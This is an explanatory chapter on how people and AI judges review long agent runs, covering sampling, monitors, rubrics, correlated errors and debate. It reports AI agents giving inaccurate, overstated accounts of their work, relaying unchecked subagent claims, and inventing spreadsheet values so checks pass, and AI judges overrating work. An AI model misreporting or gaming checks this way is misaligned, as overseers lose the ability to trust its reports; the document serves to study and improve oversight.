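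How useful a checkpoint is depends on what the agent has to show. At the last one, a statement that the result is "robust to missing data" would give the official nothing to judge. The agent could instead work out how low the missing people's earnings would have to be for the £200 gain to disappear. If those who skipped the question earn an average of x pounds a month in both groups, the two groups' averages are equal when

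0.7 × 2,100 + 0.3x = 0.9 × 1,900 + 0.1x

which gives x = 1,200. The programme therefore shows no gain if the people who didn't answer earn £1,200 a month or less. An official who has met the programme's participants can judge whether that is likely, and can stop the agent from writing that the programme works.

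## How should a person review several hours of finished work?

Suppose the official set no checkpoints and now has only the finished report on the job-training programme and the trace of the run. Reading the whole trace would take too long. Sun and colleagues collected 100 real coding sessions averaging about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, the average session is about 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading. The longest would take about 17 hours to read.

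A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would be trusting it too much. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false claims in such summaries, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the user would have seen no more than before. The false part of the claim is easy to believe because the agent had in fact changed the limit.

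A summary may also contain claims that the agent itself never checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Five steps for the survey report

A reviewer can instead read selectively, starting with the choices most likely to change the conclusion:

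1. List the consequential decisions.
2. Trace the main claims to the raw evidence.
3. Redo a sample of the work independently.
4. Ask what the agent looked for and did not find.
5. Accept the result, repair it or reject it.

Nobody seems to have tested these steps together as one procedure, so the evidence below concerns the separate steps.

Before reading the agent's conclusion, the official can begin the list by noting every choice that anyone answering the question would have to make. Here, those choices are who counts as a participant, whom to compare participants with, what counts as earnings, which months to cover, and how to handle missing or implausible answers. The official then looks up what the agent did in each case. A list from the agent can supplement the official's list but, like the agent's questions during a run, cannot replace it.

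*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used a very similar fault. Researchers planted eight defects in an AI system's plan and data analysis, then had 20 people review the work. The analysis was about who adopts an AI tool, and one defect removed the 519 people who had never used the tool from the 10,500 rows of data, which left nobody to compare the adopters with. Reviewers could find three of the eight defects only by checking a claim against its evidence.

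To check the £200 gain in this way, the official traces it back to the table it came from, then to the script that made the table, then to the records the script read. This shows that the figure is real, but it doesn't reveal the 400 missing people, because they are not in those records. Financial auditors deal with this problem by working in both directions. They trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to see whether the entries are genuine, and they trace invoices to the accounts to see whether the accounts are complete. The official can likewise pick people from the original survey file and look for them in the final data.

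A citation is weak evidence for a claim until someone has checked the source. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells that the researchers had swapped with others, citing page numbers as support.

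To redo part of the work, the official has to start again from the original files, because rerunning the agent's script would only repeat its choices. Even then, the official might be falsely reassured, because a spreadsheet ignores blank cells when it averages a column and would give the same £2,100 and £1,900 that the agent got. The official can find the problem by checking how many answers are behind each average, 700 and 900.

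Next, the official asks what the agent searched for without success. If the agent reports that the survey has no information on self-employment, the official needs to know which files and questions it looked at. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that returned only some of the matching items. When the tool's wording obscured this, 62% of the agents' answers treated the partial count as the total for the whole archive. Clear wording reduced that to zero. The official should also ask about anything the report omits, such as people who applied for the programme but didn't get a place. Omissions are hard for machines to find too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and AI systems together found 93. All seven they missed were deletions.

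The last step is to decide whether to accept the work, repair it or reject it. Repair makes sense when a fault affects only one part of the work. For example, the agent could add self-employed income to its definition of earnings and run the calculation again. The problem with the comparison group is more serious, because the whole estimate depends on that group. The official should reject the conclusion that the programme works, although a new analysis could reuse the cleaned data. If the official can't tell whether the comparison is fair, that is also a reason not to accept the report yet.

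Some teams use finer categories. The software company Vercel marks each run as "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual" and releases only the successes, according to Osmani (2026) in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*. A blocked run may simply need a password, and a manual one has reached a step that a person must take, so neither needs the same response as faulty work. Osmani also admits that he merged a feature that had passed its tests, then found a few days later that he couldn't explain how it worked. Before accepting the report, the official could test their own understanding by trying to explain to a colleague why the two groups are comparable.

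### Can software list the decisions?

An AI monitor, a model that reads another agent's work and flags things for a person, might list some of the consequential decisions. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test how well monitors find these decisions. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software projects.

- SpecGAP uses the specifications from which the researchers deleted 484 conditions. The monitor gets the shortened document and the unchanged code, and has to find the important rules that the document no longer mentions.
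- SilentSwap leaves the document intact and changes the code in five places per project. A change might, for example, score answers by similar meaning when the document requires an exact match. The project's own tests still pass. For each change the researchers wrote a special test that fails only when that change is present, so they know that each one alters the program's behaviour.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers cut each session just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor has to name the decision and point to the evidence for it.

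Two people separately reviewed the reference answers for each part and agreed on 92% to 94% of them.

The benchmark has nine measures, all from 0 to 1. They cover whether the monitor identifies the right decision, whether it finds the right evidence and, in SpecGAP, whether it asks the user a useful question. The table below gives one measure for each part. For SpecGAP it is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the monitor's findings that are right) with recall R (the share of the deleted conditions that it finds):

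F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A partly right finding counts as half. If a project has five deleted conditions and the monitor reports eight, of which three are right and one is partly right, precision is 3.5/8, recall is 3.5/5 and F1 is about 0.54. The SilentSwap score measures how closely the lines of code the monitor names overlap with the changed lines, and a missed change scores zero. For FeedbackTrace, the monitor scores 1 if it describes the same decision, consequence and question for the user as the reference answer, and 0.5 for a partial match.

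Each monitor worked once with the original material and once with an "evidence graph". A program that uses no AI model builds the graph. It cuts a trace into small pieces, such as a paragraph or a command with its result, and groups the pieces that belong to the same request. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links functions that call each other. Every piece keeps a pointer to its source.

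| Monitor | SpecGAP, without → with graph | SilentSwap, without → with graph | FeedbackTrace, without → with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
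| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph improved 22 of these 24 scores, with the largest gains in locating changed code. Two AI judges gave the SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace scores, so small differences in those columns deserve little weight. Across the six measures that relied on AI judges, the two judges agreed in 40 of 48 cases on whether the graph had helped or hurt.

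Even with the graph, no monitor scored much above 0.5 on FeedbackTrace, the part closest to reviewing a real run. Sun and colleagues examined three monitors' failures there and found that the relevant evidence had been in front of the monitor every time, so finding it was not the main difficulty. Without the graph, the same monitors did worse in longer sessions, citing at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

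Monitors also raise false alarms. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of 50 sessions that contained a decision worth flagging and 16% of 50 sessions that did not. If only one session in ten contained such a decision, 100 sessions would produce about 5 correct alerts and 14 false ones. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no alert, so its alerts would be almost useless to a reviewer.

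The researchers also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one task, a model trained on 80 extra examples got 90 of 120 test questions right, and the original got 86. On its own, Codex reported this as an improvement. With the graph and a set of review instructions, it found that eight of the extra examples came from the test data, told the user and kept the original model. In another case, it noticed that one method had been given 99 tuning attempts and the method it was compared with only one. These cases are encouraging, but the researchers picked known problems and ran each task only once with the additions and once without. Part of the benefit may also have come from the review instructions, which Codex did not have on its own.

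None of this measures whether people judge better when a monitor flags a decision for them to review. They might ignore a correct alert, or trust a report more because the monitor raised no alerts. In the interface experiment described earlier, linking claims to the trace did not increase the share of wrong answers that people caught.

### How many items should the reviewer check?

For work that contains many similar items, such as records, citations or calculations, a random sample can replace a complete check. Suppose a share f of the items is faulty and the reviewer recognises a share d of the faults they look at. The chance of seeing no fault in n items is (1 − f·d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be no more than 5%, so

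n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f·d)

If 5% of the items are faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault, n is 59. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of faults, a slightly higher share than participants caught in the interface experiment, n rises to 99. Auditors call this calculation discovery sampling.

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to check if the reviewer catches every fault | Items to check if the reviewer catches 60% |
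|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

The formula assumes a large set of items. With only 200 items, 10 of them faulty, 51 checks would be enough instead of 59.

In the survey, 400 of the 2,000 people (20%) are missing from the analysis. The official could pick 14 people at random from the original file and look for each one in the final data, which takes a few minutes. This would give the official a 95% chance of finding at least one person missing. If the official drew the sample from the agent's final data instead, they would find nobody missing, even after 1,000 checks.

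Even if a sample of 59 of the 2,000 records has no faults, up to about 100 of the rest could still be faulty. Sampling also doesn't help with a choice the agent made only once, such as the comparison group, which could be wrong even if every record in it is correct. The official has to look for that kind of fault in the list of decisions.

### How many faults are still unseen?

When two people review the same work, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a later catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was adopted for software inspection in 1992.

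Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they catch about half of all faults. Their 10 faults are then about half of the total:

N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. By the usual formula, its standard deviation is about 3 faults, so the number unseen could easily be anything from zero to about nine.

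The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for everybody, the estimate will be too low. Say a report has 10 obvious faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 faults, 8.3 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15 faults, with only about one still unseen. In fact there are 30, and about 16 are still unseen. The error arises because the faults both reviewers find are mostly the easy ones, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate.

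Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They recommend one that lets faults differ in how easy they are to find, together with a formula called the jackknife estimator. For two reviewers, the estimator's simplest form adds half the number of faults that only one reviewer found to the total number of different faults found. This gives 16 + 5 = 21 in the first example and about 16 in the second. The second estimate is still far below 30 because no formula can count faults that leave no sign in either list.

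Two AI reviewers may share even more blind spots than two people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models had judged 84 items that one grading model had confidently got wrong. The three made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

The estimate can also be too high. *Agentic Code Review* describes a trial in which four AI review tools flagged 617 places in a company's code, and 93.4% of them were flagged by only one tool. The paper cites this as a reason to use several different tools. But with so little overlap, the formula would predict a huge number of faults, even though the tools may have looked for different things or raised false alarms. Reviewers therefore have to confirm each fault before they count it, and record who found it.

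A rough estimate of the number of faults may be enough to decide whether to review the work again. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on real faults in requirements documents from a university course. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped to decide whether the documents needed another inspection. Reviewers have good reason to look again when the estimate is large, but only weak reason to stop when it is small.

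### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer is most useful if they have not seen the agent's argument. Before showing a statistician the report, the official could give them the original question and the survey files, and ask which comparison group they would use and what they would do about the missing answers. This takes much less time than a second full analysis, and the official can then check the points where the statistician's choices differ from the agent's. Sun and colleagues took a similar precaution when they checked their benchmark: they hid the first reviewer's verdicts from the second.

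The evidence for this comes from simpler settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts, up to August 2026, on working with coding agents. It describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make 199 participants think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as requiring their own answer first. Unlike explanations, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice, though they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective methods least, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. In five other experiments, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people checked AI output more when checking was easier or mistakes had worse consequences.

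These participants judged single pieces of advice, not the results of a six-hour run. Jarmak acknowledges that "nearly all of the empirical oversight evidence used here predates long-horizon agents." Seeing a conclusion first probably also influences someone who reviews a long report, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Jarmak's search was not exhaustive, so relevant studies may exist outside the review, and one person graded all the evidence.

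### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Since older studies may not apply, a team can measure its own catch rate, the share of errors its reviewers find. Someone plants known errors in a copy of a finished result, gives the copy to a reviewer and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 6 of 10, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the reviewer also finds 9 real errors, the result may contain about 15 real errors, including those 9.

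Ten planted errors are too few to estimate precisely what share of errors a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 6 of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, compared with 50% to 70% for 60 of 100. A team that reviews similar reports every month could plant one or two errors in each and combine the results over a year.

The kinds of errors a team plants matter as much as how many it plants. In Litvak's test, the best single AI system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30, but nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that authors make. A team that plants only wrong numbers won't learn whether its reviewers notice omissions. For reports like the survey analysis, it should also remove a group of records, or delete the sentence that gives the number of people who didn't answer.

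A reviewer could find every planted error by objecting to everything, so the test also has to count false alarms, which Litvak's did not. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes one clean copy of each scientific paper along with three copies that contain only four errors each, to keep them close to a typical paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures false alarms by having people verify 316 problems that an AI checker had flagged in published papers, and separately measures how many errors the checker finds by planting 90 mistakes in other papers.

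These are mostly tests of AI checkers, but the same design works for people. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. Somebody must record the planted errors and make sure the altered copy never reaches the report's users. The result applies only to similar work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rate on one agent's traces may not hold for another's, and a human reviewer's catch rate may well change in the same way.

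### How deep should the review go?

No team can give every result a second reviewer and a sample of 99 items. *Agentic Code Review* recommends matching the review effort to the damage a fault could do, how long the work will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A change to a settings file might get an automatic check and a quick look, while a change to a payment system would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by someone who knows the system. Auditors also test more where an error is likely or would be large enough to mislead someone who relies on the accounts.

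Whether a second review saves time depends on how many hours a missed fault would waste. In the earlier model of delegation, the reviewer catches 70% of bad results. Suppose a second reviewer spends another hour and a half and catches half of the bad results the first one misses. If a missed fault wastes 100 hours, the second review reduces the expected total time for delegating from 12.68 hours to 10.04. If it wastes 20 hours, the second review increases the total from 5.48 hours to 6.44. In the 100-hour case, doing the task alone would still be faster, at eight hours, but the official in the survey example doesn't have the skills for that.

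Some evidence supports concentrating review on selected cases. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only flagged cases caught about 15% more bad behaviour than having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But that study was about agents that misbehave in secret, and Jarmak warns that the result may not apply to ordinary software review.

Teams can also easily misjudge which work is risky. Jarmak points out that the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, and the code that removed 400 people from the survey was only one line. A team should therefore review a random sample of the work it considers safe. Suppose it checks all 20 of its high-risk results and a random 20 of its 200 low-risk ones. Because the sample is a tenth of the low-risk results, two faults in it suggest that about 20 of the 200 are faulty and that the team should change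 what it counts as low-risk.

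## Can other AI systems do the judging?

People have too little time to review everything in depth, so many developers use an AI judge, a second model that grades or reviews the agent's work. The judge gives a score or a verdict, unlike the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested, which point out decisions for a person to consider.

### How an AI judge works

The judge is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. It receives the task, the agent's result and sometimes the trace. Without a rubric, the instructions may be little more than "score this report from 0 to 100", and the model has to infer what makes a report good. The judge can also compare two results and pick the better one, so it doesn't need a consistent scale.

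A rubric is a written list of points, often weighted, for grading open-ended work. Gritta and colleagues used a simple one, a checklist, to grade agents' research steps. Their judge reads the entire trace, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent looked up the full race calendar. The score is the share of yes answers, weighted so that steps that are riskier to skip count more.

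A report's score depends heavily on how the rubric weights its items. Suppose a rubric for the job-training report gives three points for accounting for all 2,000 people, three for a fair comparison group and one for clearly labelled tables. The agent's report, whose conclusion is wrong, earns only the point for tables, so it scores one out of seven, or 14%. If the rubric replaces the tables item with ten one-point items on presentation, the same report earns 10 out of 16, or 63%.

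### How people check the judge

To validate a judge, people grade a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's scores, then compare their grades with those scores. At least two people should grade each item, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other.

Raw agreement can also mislead. Two graders who each accept 90% of results at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

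κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agree on 91% of results, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal AI agents, uses an AI judge. Two of the researchers scored 48 samples with the same rubric and evidence as the judge, without seeing its scores, each other's scores, or which model had done the work. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other for 98% of the samples, but the judge's score was within 0.25 of their average for only 69%. The researchers treat the judge as a way to grade at scale, not as a substitute for people.

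*ClawTrack* (2026) reports a much better result. Claude Opus 4.8 used rubrics written for each task to grade 50 single turns of agents' work. Its κ with the average of three experts' scores was 0.85, and the experts' κ with each other was 0.87. The comparison slightly favors the AI judge, because an average of three experts' scores is steadier than any one expert's. Still, an AI judge seems to do nearly as well as an expert when it has a specific rubric and a short piece of work to grade.

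For someone deciding whether to accept work, a lenient judge is usually worse than a strict one, because nobody looks again at what it passes. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and an AI judge scored 100 runs. The judge's score matched the psychologists' exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave one point for a partly met criterion and the judge gave the full two.

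### How often do experts agree? The GDPval study

Whole pieces of professional work are harder to grade than single turns. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. At least three people reviewed every task.

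For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, experts in each task's occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and professionals. Each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better.

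OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, it scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, then averaged

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

over pairs of verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same work. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

The five-point gap matters more than it looks, because two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better, nobody declares a tie and graders err independently. Two experts who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 70.8% implies that an expert is right about 82% of the time. The automatic grader agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, which implies that it is right about 74% of the time and makes nearly 50% more mistakes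 than an expert. These assumptions are too simple, because experts also weighed style and format, and some of their disagreements have no right answer.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Judging therefore gets harder for both people and machines as agents improve. The automatic grader also agreed less with experts about the output of capable OpenAI models, which are related to it. OpenAI excluded 12 tasks that the grader often could not judge reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by human experts.

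The scores have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A win or tie doesn't mean the work is ready to use, because the professional's version may have had faults too, and the score doesn't show how bad the other 15% is. The tasks are also unusually clear. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified, but few would have rated the official's question about the training programme that way.

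A newer model doesn't always do better on such work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of GDPval, put GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. Astra also took far fewer turns per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. On GDP.pdf, a separate test with professional documents, Astra met every criterion in only 31% of attempts.

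### Grading 18 hours of financial work

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer work. Its 25 tasks require complete financial models, which are large linked spreadsheets that investors use to value a company or plan a takeover. Human experts needed an average of 18.3 hours for each task they attempted. A finance professional wrote the rubrics, which have up to 140 criteria. Each rubric first rules out unusable work, such as a spreadsheet of fixed numbers with no formulas, so that such work can't earn points for good presentation.

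Experts graded ten of the tasks, spending over two and a half hours on each. They gave other experts' work an average of 77.2%, GPT-5.4's 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's 61.8%. They thought six of the ten Opus spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the experts'.

The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read the spreadsheets and look up the companies' official filings. When it had only a rough scoring guide written by someone without financial training, its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' scores. With the full rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, which still leaves over 60% of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained.

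Even with the rubric, the judge's scores were too high. Across all 25 tasks, it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 83.0%, both higher than the experts' average for human work. The size of the gap is uncertain because experts graded only ten tasks, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently overrated the work. They also found that it favoured work by its own model, Sonnet.

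Some of the faults were easy to miss. In several spreadsheets, the agent had inserted invented values to make the balance sheet balance. A rubric whose only criterion is that the sheet balances would reward this.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) shows that AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing with a person. Three judges from different companies graded 92 runs in which agents built websites from design files. The average agreement between the judges (κ) was 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with rubrics written by experienced engineers. The engineers' version had half as many rubrics, which may account for part of the gain.

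A human expert then compared the finished websites. On individual runs, the expert and the AI judges agreed little more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08), though they did agree about which agent was worst overall. The expert alone cast all 135 votes, so some of the disagreement may reflect personal taste. Errors on single runs can average out when a developer compares agents over many runs, but not when an official must accept or reject a single report.

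| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gritta and colleagues | Whether the agent took particular steps | 94% to 99% of answers |
| *ClawTrack* | Single turns, with a rubric | κ of 0.85 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two deliverables is better | 66% of verdicts |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Whole financial models, with a rubric | Correlation of 0.62 |
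| Gupta and Chandwani | Whole website projects, run by run | κ of 0.08 |

The rows use different measures, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, judges appear to do best on specific questions whose answers are visible in the material, and worst on the overall quality of long work.

### The bugs that a code reviewer would have caught

Finding faults in code is a more specific task than grading it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

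That is better than it sounds, because these bugs had already got past skilled engineers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. Code Review flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers disagreed with fewer than 1% of the findings.

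But about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through. The test covers only bugs that caused an incident and that somebody later traced, so it can't measure how many less noticeable faults the reviewer misses. It also leaves out code that works but that nobody can maintain.

How much the tool helps depends on how people review code once they have it. According to O'Reilly, human reviewers at Anthropic now skim most pull requests for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that the review agents have checked whether the code works. Suppose that people used to catch 60 of every 100 serious bugs. If the tool catches a third of the other 40 and people review as before, about 27 get through. But if people stop looking for such bugs and the tool catches only half of the 60, another 30 get through, for a total of 57, compared with 40 before anyone had the tool. These numbers are invented,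 and the tool may catch far more than half of the bugs that people used to catch. Anthropic tested it only on bugs that people had missed, so the test doesn't show how many of the others it would catch.

Engineers also wrote the code in that test, whereas Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. A Claude reviewer might be worse at finding Claude's mistakes than at finding engineers' mistakes.

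### What happens when models make the same mistakes?

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, 200 of them bad, and a judge flags 70% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones. If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the agent, it might flag only half as many of the bad results.

| | Judge flags 70% of bad results | Judge flags 35% of bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results flagged | 140 | 70 |
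| Good results flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Bad results passed | 60 | 130 |
| Good results passed | 720 | 720 |
| Share of passed work that is bad | 7.7% | 15.3% |

If the judge and the agent have the same blind spots, the share of bad work after judging is not much lower than the original 20%. More than half of the judge's flags are false alarms, up from about a third.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A second judge with the same 70% and 10% rates, whose errors were independent of the first judge's, would cut the 60 bad results to 18, or 2.7% of what both judges pass. If it missed the same bad results as the first judge, all 60 would remain.

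*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since people would also tend to choose the same tempting answer. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared origins.

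Choosing another company's model does not guarantee independence. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models for the same reason. This seriously limits the use of a weaker model to judge a stronger one, at least when the judge relies on its own answer.

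Newer studies find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. That doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

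*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. If M models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 15 models and a correlation of 0.65, that is about 1.5. These were small models, so the figure may not hold for the larger ones that usually serve as judges.

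All these tests have known answers, which makes shared errors easier to measure on them than on a policy report. Shared errors are a plausible danger in such a report, because dropping incomplete records is common practice and a judge trained on similar text may not flag it. Giving the judge different information may help more than adding another model. A judge given the original survey file and told to count the people at each stage could find that 400 are missing, even if it would have dropped their records itself.

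### Critique and debate

An AI system can also help a person or a weaker model judge work they could not assess alone. In critique, a model writes specific objections, and the judge checks those instead of the whole work. This is useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. Anthropic says the login bug was easy to miss but obvious once the tool pointed it out. In the survey, the objection "400 of the 2,000 people are missing" takes a minute to confirm.

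Precise objections are also easier to act on. In Gupta and Chandwani's study, agents recovered from 30 of 33 syntax errors, where the software gives an exact message, but from only one of six configuration errors, where the message was vague. Six cases are very few, and the feedback came from software rather than an AI critic, but a vague comment from an AI critic would probably be no more useful.

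AI critics can also invent faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Other objections are harder to confirm. If a critic says that the comparison group is unfair, the official may not know whether to believe it. Debate is meant to help in such cases. Two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose weaknesses in each other's case. If a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, a judge who could not have found the flaw may still be able to see which model is right.

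The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), in which judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story, so the judges had some reliable evidence. Later that year, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

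More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The claims were short and had known answers. None of these experiments asked anyone to judge hours of agent work.

For the survey, a debate could work well if one side pointed out that people often apply for training just after losing a job. The official knows this from experience and could see why it matters. The debate would fail if neither side thought of this, which is more likely when both debaters are copies of the same model. Telling one debater to attack the report helps only if that debater can find the flaw.

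### What people still have to do

The case for AI judges is strong where there is a lot of work to check. They don't tire, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen. They also do some kinds of checking better than people, as the automatic classifier did in that experiment. Without an AI judge, most agent output may get only a quick glance or no review at all.

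Somebody still has to choose the rubric, and the choice can decide the result, as the two versions for the survey report show. An AI system can draft one, but in Gupta and Chandwani's study the judges agreed better when they used rubrics written by experts. Experts will not always want the same rubric, given how often GDPval's graders disagreed. A rubric for the training programme also depends on how much a small gain in earnings is worth, which the department should decide.

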